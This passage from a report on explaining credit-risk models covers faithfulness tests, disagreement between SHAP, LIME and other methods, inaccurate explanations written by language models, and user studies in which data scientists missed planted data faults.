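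Alcarva's figures suggest that credit models can have this fault too. His logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. In his data 15.2% of applicants defaulted, so predicting 15.2% for everybody would score 0.152 × 0.848, or 0.129. Unless the test applications had a much higher default rate than the rest, the model's probabilities were less accurate than that constant prediction, even though the model ranked applicants well above chance. Its probabilities were probably too high or too low overall.

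### Where explanations are quicker than accuracy figures

A reviewer who looked only at the AUC would struggle to catch several of these faults. Leakage raises the AUC, so it looks like an improvement. Duplicating an input may not change the AUC at all. A spike at the mean barely changes it, and a reversed direction may change it by less than the difference between two training runs. Explanations can expose all four faults within minutes, before the lender makes any loans with the model.

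Explanations are especially good at revealing problems that nobody thought to look for. Chen and colleagues describe a pneumonia dataset in which heart rate was missing for 91% of patients and entered as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, the normal range, and the model assigned that range an elevated risk. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. The elevated risk was easy to see on the model's curve, and counting the patients in that range explained it.

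That division of labour also suits credit models. A reviewer can use a strange curve or an unexpected rank to decide which column to investigate, and querying that column often takes less time than arguing about what the chart means. This works only if the explanation is accurate and the reviewer notices what is odd about it, and neither is certain. She should check the overall default level and the changed population without waiting for a suspicious chart, because the charts would look ordinary with either fault. She should also check the proxy without waiting, since district's bar in the ranking was only 0.06.

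## How to check that the explanation is accurate

Unlike the curves of a glassbox model, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, or correct in a sense the reviewer doesn't expect. She needs evidence that the chart matches the model before she takes comfort from a smooth income curve or a small bar for district.

### Faithfulness and its tests

Researchers call this match faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can be faithful even if the model is poor.

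A complex model doesn't come with a correct explanation to compare against. Researchers instead change some of the applicant's inputs, rerun the model, and see whether the prediction moves as the explanation implies. Let $s(x)$ be the predicted risk of a refused applicant $x$, and let $R$ be the inputs that the explanation picks out as important. Three common tests are:

- Comprehensiveness is $s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$, where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the file without the inputs in $R$. If the model depended on those inputs, the predicted risk should drop a long way, so higher is better.
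- Sufficiency is $s(x)-s(x^{R})$, where $x^{R}$ keeps only the inputs in $R$. If those inputs were enough to produce the prediction, the drop should be small, so lower is better.
- Infidelity is $\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)])^2\bigr]$, where $I$ is a random change to the inputs and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. It is the average squared gap between the change in risk that the attributions imply and the change that happens, so lower is better.

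Two of these tests can conflict. Suppose a model adds a total of 15 points of risk if an applicant has missed a payment, gone bankrupt, or both. For an applicant with both, the explanation cites only the missed payment. It passes the sufficiency test because keeping only the missed payment leaves all 15 points in place. It fails the comprehensiveness test because removing the missed payment also leaves them in place, due to the bankruptcy. The missed payment was enough to add the 15 points but wasn't necessary, and calling it "important" could mean either.

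Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three tests can conflict over the same prediction. They build a score with four inputs that equals 20 when all four are present, and compare three explanations of it. They treat the two inputs with the highest attributions as the important ones.

| Attributions of the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
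|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly matches how the score changes when one input is removed at a time, which is all the infidelity test measures here. But its top two inputs alone produce a score of only 1, so it ranks last on sufficiency. B ranks first on sufficiency, and C ranks first on comprehensiveness. Because the score is artificial, the proof shows that the tests can conflict, but not how often they do on real credit models.

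Readers learn little from a report that an explanation "scored well on faithfulness" unless the developer names the test. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on the explanation's purpose. On that view, a reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a leaked input, such as account reviews, should care most about a removal test, which checks whether predictions change without that input.

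Researchers designed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text, where they can delete words, but most credit models need a value for every input. The tester therefore has to replace each removed value with another, which may create an applicant who could not exist, such as one with no card accounts and 90% card utilisation. The model's training data contained no such files, so a poor result may reflect the unrealistic file rather than the explanation.

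### Several Shapley values for one applicant

The same question of what to substitute affects Shapley values, whose versions differ in how they fill in absent inputs.

In an invented example, a lender has 100 past applicants, of whom 40 have high card utilisation, 20 have a missed payment, and 16 have both. The model starts everyone at a 5% risk of default, then adds 10 percentage points for high utilisation and 5 for a missed payment. Its average prediction is 10%, and it predicts 20% for an applicant with both.

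Marginal Shapley values fill in an absent input from all 100 applicants, whatever the other inputs are. When only high utilisation is known, the chance of filling in a missed payment therefore stays at 20%. Conditional Shapley values fill in the absent input only from applicants who share the known value. Of the 40 applicants with high utilisation, 16 have a missed payment, so the chance rises to 40%.

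| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 10% | 10% |
| Only high utilisation known | 16% | 17% |
| Only missed payment known | 14% | 18% |
| Both known | 20% | 20% |
| Attribution of utilisation | 6 points | 4.5 points |
| Attribution of missed payment | 4 points | 5.5 points |

For example, the conditional attribution of utilisation is the average of 7 points (from 10% to 17%) and 2 points (from 18% to 20%). The two inputs swap places in the ranking even though the model, the applicant and the past data are the same, and neither calculation contains an error.

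The marginal version is usually closer to what a reviewer wants when looking for faults. Lowering this applicant's utilisation would take 10 points off the prediction and clearing the missed payment would take off 5, which matches the order of the marginal attributions. The conditional order reflects how much each fact helps someone guess the prediction, partly because a missed payment makes high utilisation likely. A conditional attribution can be positive for an input that the model ignores. If the model added nothing for a missed payment, the missed payment would still have a conditional attribution of 2 points. A reviewer could then object to an input that has no effect on anybody's loan. The marginal version shares a drawback with the removal tests, because it can average over combinations of inputs that no real applicant has.

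A third option replaces absent inputs with a single reference applicant's values, and the choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. Suppose every 10 percentage points of utilisation add 0.2 to the log-odds and a missed payment adds 0.8. An applicant has 80% utilisation and one missed payment. Compared with an ideal customer who has 10% utilisation and no missed payments, utilisation contributes 1.4 and the missed payment 0.8. Compared with a barely approved customer who has 60% utilisation and no missed payments, utilisation contributes only 0.4, so the missed payment ranks first.

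Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed this approach for choosing the reasons in refusal letters, and illustrated it with a favourable reference, the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the letter should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. They also show that a Shapley ranking can leave out the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure were wrong, correcting it alone would remove the whole 4, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

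### When two methods disagree

Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) give early evidence from credit data in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*. They trained a small neural network on FICO's HELOC files and explained it with three methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for slightly altered copies of an applicant's data. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients measure how the network's output changes between a reference applicant and the real one. The researchers' benchmark was the seven strongest inputs of a logistic regression trained on the same data. Integrated Gradients found all seven, DeepLIFT six and LIME two.

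A method that described the network perfectly could still disagree with the logistic regression used as the benchmark, because the two models, though both 73% accurate, may make their predictions differently. The comparison therefore doesn't show that LIME was the least faithful method. A more reliable finding is that changing the reference applicant could alter an explanation as much as changing the applicant's own file did. There is no obvious neutral reference applicant, since the network gave an applicant with no credit history a risk of almost 100%.

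Explanation methods disagree similarly on newer credit data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used SHAP and LIME to explain a default model that combined four sets of boosted trees with a neural network. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of their top three. LIME's first-ranked input, owning a home outright, was eleventh under SHAP. They averaged the two sets of scores to get a more robust ranking, then concluded that averaging made little sense when the methods disagreed so much about order.

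In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) study what practitioners do about such conflicts. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. This person would trust the same prediction if given the first explanation but not if given the second.

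Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six explanation methods disagreed on several datasets, including German Credit, a public dataset that describes 1,000 loan applicants using 20 inputs. The methods generally disagreed more there than on COMPAS, which describes American criminal defendants using seven inputs. On both datasets, they disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining a logistic regression.

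Twenty-five people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, took part in a separate online study. Each saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction by a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, and participants were asked to assume the prediction of high risk was correct. They judged how much the charts agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, said which chart they would rely on and why. In 68% of responses, participants said the charts mostly or completely disagreed.

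When two explanations disagreed and one came from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose the least popular method, Gradient × Input, in 7.0% of the disagreements that included it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that one chart matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants could not test either chart against the network, so the study does not show whether they chose well.

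Krishna and colleagues also report that, of 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) described either an arbitrary rule or no way of resolving them. Seven had a personal rule, such as a favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two proposed a measure such as fidelity. This is weak evidence about practitioners in general, and the online study wasn't about credit. But relying on intuition matches what Bhatt and colleagues heard from organisations, and it carries the same risk of hiding a fault.

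### Explanations written by language models

Some lenders and software firms want to replace the bar chart with a paragraph written by a language model. The language model can either put attributions from a method such as SHAP into words or infer from the applicant's file why the credit model gave that score.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, compared the two on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2011. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 24 inputs, then ranked the inputs for each of 500 applicants, using coefficients for the logistic regression and SHAP for XGBoost. They tested the language models GPT-4-turbo, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

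When the language models received the ranking, they reproduced it with only one error in 3,000 outputs. That output gave a count of delinquencies for the "past 2 months" when the input covered two years. But the models only had to copy a list of names in the same order into a fixed format, and the instructions forbade any explanation, so the test did not measure whether they would have written accurate sentences.

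In the unaided task, the language models were given the applicant's data and the predicted risk, and picked the four most important inputs. The table gives the average share of their picks that were also in the credit model's top four. Some runs also included two solved examples, the applicants with the highest and lowest predicted risk.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
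|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give 16.7% on average, so several of these results are worse than chance. The measure is a little harsh, because the inputs include near-duplicates, such as the lowest and highest FICO score, and a language model was marked wrong for picking the other one of a pair. Even so, these outputs are too inaccurate to use as explanations of the credit model.

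All three language models now have stronger successors, which might score better but can't fully solve the problem, because the prompt contains almost nothing about how the credit model works. Two credit models of the same type could give an applicant the same 23% risk for different reasons. The prompt would be identical for both, so a single answer could not be right about both. The language model can offer a plausible account of why someone with this file might default, but a reviewer looking for faults needs the credit model's actual reasons, especially the implausible ones.

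Giving a language model the attributions doesn't guarantee accurate prose either, as Pratama and Tseng found when they checked a narrative from their own system. The system gave phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the four largest combined SHAP and LIME attributions with their directions, along with the applicant's details and lists of generally important inputs. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% risk of default.

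The paragraph phi-2 wrote was fluent and gave the right risk level. It gave the applicant's age, income and venture as reasons for the risk, but all three had negative attributions, meaning they lowered the predicted risk, and age wasn't among the four attributions in the prompt. It didn't mention the size of the loan, whose attribution of +0.33 was nearly three times the next largest.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's output reflected general beliefs about credit rather than the numbers. This could explain the venture, which sounds risky, but it doesn't explain income very well, since people usually believe that a high income makes a borrower safer. They also point out that the sign of income's attribution varied across applicants, with the more common sign appearing in only 53% of cases. This is weak evidence of instability, because in a sensible model an above-average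 income lowers the predicted risk and a below-average one raises it, so both signs should be common.

Pratama and Tseng state clearly that this one narrative from one small language model gives no failure rate. Geng and colleagues used much larger models but never asked them for prose. Neither study shows how often a current language model would reverse the direction of an attribution when it writes up credit explanations. To find out, someone would have to generate several hundred narratives and compare each with the numbers it describes.

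A narrative that accurately reports a model's attributions can also mislead readers about the reasons behind a decision. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, an earlier default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, although it was one of the strongest in a logistic regression on the same data. They put this down to the loan grade, which already reflects the applicant's credit history. A narrative based on the attributions would mention the grade but omit the default that had worsened it.

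### Checks to make before relying on an explanation

The first check is to run a second explanation method, preferably one that works differently, because agreement between similar methods is weak evidence of accuracy. Krishna and colleagues found that Gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, consistently agreed with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, while methods from different pairs often disagreed. If two methods conflict over the effect of a bankruptcy, the reviewer can change the bankruptcy entry in the file, rerun the credit model and see which way the risk moves, rather than rely on the method with the better reputation. This shows only the effect of changing that one entry, but it tests the model directly.

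Repeated runs show how much of a chart is noise. Many explanation methods draw random samples, so the reviewer should explain the same applicants several times with different random seeds and background populations, without retraining the model. If debt gets 8 points in one run and 5 in the next while missed payments stay at 7, the reviewer can't tell which of the two matters more. Retraining the model and explaining it again is a separate check, because changes in the results can then come from real differences between the two models as well as from noise in the explanation. Stable results don't prove accuracy, since a method can make the same error every time.

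A reviewer can detect that kind of error by testing the explanation software on a model whose workings she already knows. She writes a simple formula, which can include an input that has no effect, and uses it to score the lender's real applicants, because their data contain the correlations that cause problems. She then runs the software on the formula as if it were the credit model. The two-input model above, with its 100 applicants, would work as a test. Attributions of 6 and 4 would mean that the software computes marginal values, and 4.5 and 5.5 would mean conditional ones. Software that passes may still be inaccurate on a model made of hundreds of trees.

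The reviewer should also find out who produced the explanations and with what settings. Someone can deliberately produce explanations that misrepresent a model, so an independent validator should generate her own.

If the explanation is in prose, the practitioner has to compare it with the underlying numbers, even when those numbers come from a glassbox model. Pratama and Tseng propose three comparisons: every input in the text should be among those supplied, each should raise or lower the risk as the text says, and the text should mention the input with the largest attribution. Their faulty narrative fails all three. They think the comparisons take little enough effort to run automatically on every narrative, and they would fall back on a fixed template when one fails. A program can easily match names, but it is harder to extract directions from free text such as "despite a good income",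 so a lender that wants reliable automatic checks may do better to use fixed sentences from the start.

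## How many faults practitioners find and how confident they are

An accurate explanation can expose a model's fault only if someone notices the fault in it. Researchers have tested how often data scientists do so by showing them explanations of models with planted faults. The best-known experiment used an income model. A later, much smaller one repeated it with a credit model and bank staff.

### Ten data scientists at a bank

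Baghele (2021) ran the credit version at ING, a large Dutch bank, for a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*. The study closely follows the income experiment that Kaur and colleagues had published a year earlier. Baghele wrote to 148 people at the bank and recruited ten for the main sessions. All ten worked with machine learning, but Baghele doesn't report how many built or approved credit models.

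The model used the HELOC files to predict whether a home-equity borrower would fall 90 days behind within two years. Five participants saw SHAP charts and five saw the charts of a generalized additive model (GAM). They had about an hour with a notebook that also contained the data and the model's accuracy. They thought aloud as they answered questions about particular inputs. Alongside their answers, they rated from 1 to 7 their confidence that they understood the explanation and that it was reasonable.

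| Issue | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Average months on file set to 78, the mean, for 10% of the borrowers who repaid | 9 of 10 |
| One category under several names | "Unknown", "unavailable" and "not known" as three separate kinds of delinquency | 1 of 10 |
| Duplicated input | Total number of credit accounts, entered twice under similar names | 2 of 10 |
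| Arbitrary bands | Months since the oldest account opened, cut into eight bands | 1 of 10 |
| Outliers | Extreme values of an external risk score | 1 of 10 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model by studying 20 misclassified applicants | 4 of 10 |
| Unclear charts | A question about what the axes meant | 3 of 10 |

Only the first four rows are planted faults. The outliers were probably in the data already, and the last two rows concern the limits of the charts. The ten participants noticed the four planted faults 13 times out of a possible 40, or about a third of the time. Nine of those 13 were the same fault, the spike at 78 months. Participants noticed the other three faults 4 times out of a possible 30.

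Even these figures are generous, because each question about a planted fault named the faulty input, and Baghele gave credit to anyone who said they would want to investigate, whether or not they worked out what was wrong. Baghele also did all the marking alone because the recordings were confidential.

Participants' average confidence was 4.9 out of 7 for understanding the explanations and 4.6 for finding them reasonable. But when Baghele asked how likely they were to deploy the model based on the explanation, the average answer was only 2.85.

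A model with these faults should not go live, but the participants' low rating is less impressive given their reasons, most of which had little to do with the planted faults. They said that the accuracy was too low, that they could not see how the inputs correlated, and that they did not fully understand the explanations. Some wanted to ask the business side whether the model made sense. Asking about correlations was sensible, because a table of them would have exposed the duplicated input at once. Modest accuracy, however, is normal for HELOC data (the two models that Modarres and colleagues compared were right 73% of the time). The same ten people might have been much more confident in an equally faulty model of something easier to predict. Baghele never showed them a sound credit model, so their low rating may reflect general caution.

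Noticing something odd did not always make participants less confident. One asked why the GAM's curve jumped at its peak, called the jump interesting, and then gave 7 out of 7 for how well they understood the explanation and how reasonable they found it. Another asked whether the two counts of accounts were the same input. They were, but the participant went on to describe a different effect for each. Baghele found that five of the ten participants noticed a problem but did not pursue it.

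A third participant suspected leakage. People who have defaulted can seldom open more accounts, so the number of accounts might partly record the outcome that the model was supposed to predict. The participant dropped the idea because the input had a low SHAP value and they thought a leak would have ranked higher. But this input was one of the two duplicates, which share their importance between them, so its low value was poor evidence against a leak.

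### Eleven data scientists and a model of income

Kaur and colleagues ran their sessions with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six participants used a GAM and five used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. Both models used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and both were about 90% accurate. The table below compares the results with those from the bank.

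| Issue | What participants faced | Noticed by | Same issue at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the mean, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Duplicated input | Level of education, entered as two inputs | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
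| Arbitrary bands | Weekly working hours cut into four bands, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Changed population | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 | Not tested |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model by studying 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants identified 2.5 of the six issues on average (the counts in the table imply 2.6). Participants could answer the questions about the changed population and the 20 misclassified people from a general knowledge of machine learning, and they succeeded in 18 of 22 cases. They had to notice the other four issues, which were planted faults, in the charts or the data, and did so in 11 of 44 cases. The scoring was as lenient as at the bank, because the questions named the affected inputs and any mention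 of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as a success.

Their confidence was higher than at the bank. It averaged 5.6 out of 7 for understanding the charts and 5.0 for finding the explanations reasonable. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 misclassified people, where most participants realised they had too little information. It was higher on the questions about planted faults, although most participants missed those faults.

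The confidence rating of 5.6 out of 7 and the quarter of faults found measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that participants were wildly overconfident. Nobody asked participants how many faults they thought they had found, and a rating of 5.6 doesn't mean that they expected to be right 80% of the time. Someone can read a chart correctly, see the spike in it, and still miss the fault because they believe the spike is real.

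Several people did roughly that. One saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income, wrote "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and rated their confidence 7 out of 7. That check could not have worked, because the false ages were in the data as well as in the model, so a test on the same data would tend to agree with the chart. The test was a reasonable check of the explanation's accuracy, but the participant treated it as a check of the data.

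Some participants also trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available, including one who admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were. None of the ten at the bank gave the tool's popularity as a reason.

The largest difference between the two groups is in the missing values, which nine of ten noticed at the bank and only four of 11 at the technology company. If both groups were equally good at spotting such a spike, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. (It is also the largest of several gaps, so it deserves a little less weight than that figure suggests.)

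Baghele suspects that familiar inputs make people less critical, because they already have ideas about what the effect should be. Most people expect earnings to peak in middle age, so they can easily explain a spike at 38, but hardly anybody has a view on borrowers whose accounts are 78 months old on average. Alternatively, bank staff may be more used to looking for this kind of fault. Three of the four people Baghele interviewed beforehand said they routinely looked for anomalies, and one of them also mentioned missing data. A sample of ten is too small to show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for credit, where some inputs, such as income, are familiar to everybody and others mean something only to specialists.

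### A survey with the labels swapped

Kaur and colleagues tested their findings on a larger group by surveying 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same income data with the same planted faults. They recruited through a technology company's mailing lists and social media. Participants could not explore the data themselves but saw the results of commands that people in the earlier sessions had often run.

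The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Two groups saw charts from the GAM and two saw SHAP charts. Within each pair, one group saw the real explanations. The other saw explanations in which the researchers had kept the real bar sizes but rearranged the inputs' names, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important and vice versa.

With both real and swapped labels, the GAM groups read the charts more accurately than the SHAP groups, were more confident that they understood them, and found the task less demanding. This supports using glassbox models, but the software also drew the two sets of charts differently, so some of the advantage may come from clearer graphics.

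When Kaur and colleagues asked participants what the score axis represented, only 5.6% described it accurately for the charts of single predictions, and 1.9% for the global rankings. For each type of chart, about half of the participants had no correct idea, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions. In a credit review, someone who made that mistake would read the attribution for an applicant's debt as the applicant's risk of default.

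Participants who saw explanations made nonsensical by swapped labels were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users ended up more sceptical than SHAP users. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring because it means that people respond to what the charts contain, not just to their presence.

The researchers falsified the explanations but left the models unchanged. Participants rated the false explanations about as reasonable as the real ones and lost confidence in the models instead, which is only partly reassuring. A validator who made the same mistake would send a model back to its developer when the fault was in the explanation software. That would do less harm than approving a bad model, but nobody would fix the software.

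More worryingly, about two-thirds of the 197 participants leaned towards deploying the model. They rated its readiness for use from 1 to 7 at the end of the survey, and 14.2% gave a neutral rating and 18.3% a low one. The ratings did not differ significantly between people who saw real explanations and people who saw swapped ones. High ratings were not a good result even in the groups that saw real explanations, because all four groups were judging a model trained on data with planted faults.

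A further analysis by Kaur and colleagues may explain why people lost confidence in the model but remained just as willing to deploy it. After adjusting for the other things they measured, an extra point of confidence that the model was reasonable was associated with a deployment rating only 0.23 points higher. Even a sizeable loss of confidence would then lower the deployment rating very little, and a comparison between two groups of about 100 people could easily miss such a small effect. The result therefore doesn't prove that nonsensical explanations had no influence on deployment, but it suggests that other factors mostly determined the ratings.

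*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) reports a similar result from retail sales forecasting. Among 75 practitioners and researchers, explanations of a model's large errors helped people understand the errors but did not change their trust or confidence in the model.

### Why people said they would deploy the model

Most participants in the income survey who rated the model highly relied on intuition from their earlier work with machine learning. One said the performance figures looked good and, in their experience, figures like these were enough reason to try the model and see whether it worked. Some of these participants said they would persuade a customer by asking them to trust the participant's judgement.

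This fits the low ratings at the bank, where participants complained about accuracy. If reviewers judge readiness mostly by the performance figures, they will tend to approve accurate models that have faults and reject inaccurate ones that have none. The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the difference, since Baghele asked how likely people were to deploy the model based on the explanation, while Kaur and colleagues asked how ready the model was.

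Other participants in the survey accepted the charts at face value and came up with reasons why they made sense. One, who had real SHAP charts, approved of a higher predicted income for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to have inherited assets. Another, whose charts had swapped labels, thought that education, full-time work, marriage and race together described a high earner in a way that "makes actual sense". Such explanations take little effort and are as easy to produce for a false chart as for a true one, so being able to give one is weak evidence that the model is sound.

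Participants who gave low ratings had usually either noticed something suspicious, such as the spike in the late thirties, or refused to judge without more tests. One was troubled that marital status was the strongest predictor, and asked whether a lender should then approve married people and turn down single ones. Those who wanted more tests complained that they had seen no overall test score or confidence interval. Kaur and colleagues regard the people who gave low ratings as the ones who used the explanations properly, as a starting point for further investigation.

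Experience with machine learning helped somewhat. People who had used it for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience also tended to give lower deployment ratings. However, the correlation between experience and confidence that the model was reasonable was only −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in that confidence. There were exceptions. One participant with two months of experience worried that the spike described a narrow group who would soon grow older. Another, with four years of experience and charts whose labels were swapped, saw no red flags.

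Survey participants who said they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Those who were more confident that the explanations were reasonable tended to give higher deployment ratings, while those who read the charts more accurately tended to give slightly lower ones. Participants also called false charts reasonable about as readily as real ones. A committee that hears from a confident reviewer should therefore ask whether the reviewer is confident about understanding the chart or about the chart being reasonable.

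All of these links come from analyses that Kaur and colleagues had not planned in advance, so they are best treated as clues.

### From income to credit

The bank sessions used the right kind of model but included only ten people. The income survey had nearly 200 participants, but they judged a model that no lender would deploy and received a $20 gift card regardless of their answers. Real credit reviews differ from these studies in several ways that affect how far the results apply. Some of these differences should help reviewers find more faults, while others should lead them to find fewer.

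Time is the clearest advantage of a real review. A validator may have weeks, with full access to the data and permission to retrain the model. Some of the bank participants had not read the dataset description before their session. A credit specialist also knows things about the inputs that the charts don't show, such as when staff record them. And validators are accountable for their conclusions, which should make them more careful than volunteers.

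A lender also uses more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had a 10% chance of noticing a fault and worked independently, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them noticed it. In practice they look at the same charts and hear each other's opinions, so the gain is probably smaller.

However, a real reviewer has to decide where to look. The experimenters' questions directed participants to the affected inputs, whereas a credit model may come with dozens of curves and no hint about which one is wrong. The experiments also gave full credit for a vague doubt, but in practice a doubt won't stop a launch unless someone follows it up. Many people who review credit models know the business better than they know machine learning, and in the survey less machine learning experience was associated with less accurate reading. Survey participants also talked themselves into accepting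 nonsense even though they had nothing to gain, while a business owner who needs the model by the end of the quarter has a commercial reason to accept a convenient story about a spike.

Lenders have firm expectations about credit, which should help them notice when a model treats missed payments as a good sign. The same expectations could also make them accept a leaked input that sounds sensible, such as account reviews.

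Neither set of sessions covered all the faults that matter most in lending. They provide counts for missing values filled with the mean and for duplicated inputs, but not for a leaked input, a reversed direction, a proxy for ethnicity or a wrong overall default level. The success with the changed population is hard to generalize to lending, because Kaur and colleagues asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. A lender moving from branch customers to a price-comparison website may have nobody who asks the equivalent question.

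People therefore noticed a quarter to a third of the planted faults in a short session when someone had pointed them to the right input. This is not a reliable estimate of what a particular bank's validators will catch, because nobody knows how far the differences offset one another. But the figures give a lender good reason to doubt a reviewer who assumes that a serious fault would be obvious from the charts.

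### Whether practitioners expect to catch errors

In a South Korean study, *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports*, Kim (2026) asked practitioners in a field close to lending for their own view of this. The study describes a system for monitoring guarantees on rental deposits. Korean tenants often pay a landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent, and a public institution repays the tenant if the landlord can't. A forecasting model predicts next month's rate of failed repayments for each region and type of housing. A language model then turns the forecast, its main inputs and similar past cases into a written report for analysts.

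Kim asked 51 practitioners, including people who screen guarantees and people who manage failed ones, to rate one sample report on five-point scales. Support for a pilot averaged 4.37, with 90.2% agreeing, and the same share agreed that the report presented its evidence in a form they could check. Being able to detect errors or overstatements in the explanation received the lowest of the eight ratings, averaging 3.78, with 62.7% agreeing.

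Forty-six respondents supported a pilot, and 32 thought they could detect errors. At least 14 supporters therefore wanted to try the reports without being convinced they would notice a mistake in one. That can be sensible if someone else checks the reports. Respondents also asked for safeguards, with 15 wanting controls on overstatement and 13 wanting automatic checks for numerical errors.

These ratings measure only how well respondents thought they could detect errors. Kim did not plant errors in the report and count who found them, so the 32 may have been right about their abilities or badly wrong. They were also a convenience sample judging a single report, and the system tracks risk across regions and housing types rather than deciding individual loans. The study is still relevant to credit because it shows that experienced practitioners can support using a system while doubting their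 own ability to catch its mistakes. A lender that asks reviewers only whether they support a launch would not learn about such doubts.

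## Whether reviewers do better with explanations than without

Everyone in the sessions at the bank and the technology company had explanations, so the low detection rates there don't show that explanations do harm. People without them might have noticed even fewer faults. Testing this requires a comparison group that examines the same model without explanations. Two experiments on whole models included such a group, but they used census data on income and photographs of dogs. The only study with a comparison group that used credit data looked at single cases rather than a whole model.

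### An income model with and without ready-made charts

Harmanpreet Kaur, who led the earlier income experiments, later tested this question directly with Conrad and colleagues in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They divided 119 machine learning practitioners into five groups and reused the census data with two of the planted faults, the false ages and the duplicated level of education. All participants had a notebook with the data, a model and its accuracy, and answered questions in an online survey.

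Two groups saw static charts from either a GAM or SHAP. Two more used interactive tools, which let them edit a person's details, regroup the data and compare predictions. The comparison group had a boosted-tree model and no built-in charts.

| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in charts | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
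| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (interactive, GAM) | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| Google's What-If Tool (interactive, SHAP) | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants spent five times less time and were 17% less accurate with static explanations. The 17% is a difference in percentage points on five multiple-choice questions, or slightly less than one question, not the share of faults missed. The questions covered, for example, which input people would remove if they had to, which ages were most likely to go with a high income, and why the model had misclassified someone. Participants separately rated how likely the data was to contain each kind of error, and those who answered more questions correctly were somewhat more likely to suspect errors (correlation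 0.30).

All four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%, only slightly above chance. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average.

### Stopping at a good-enough answer

Kaur and colleagues explain the result by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an answer that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. People often do this, as when a diner orders the most popular dish without reading the whole menu. It becomes a problem when what makes an answer seem good enough has little to do with whether it is right.

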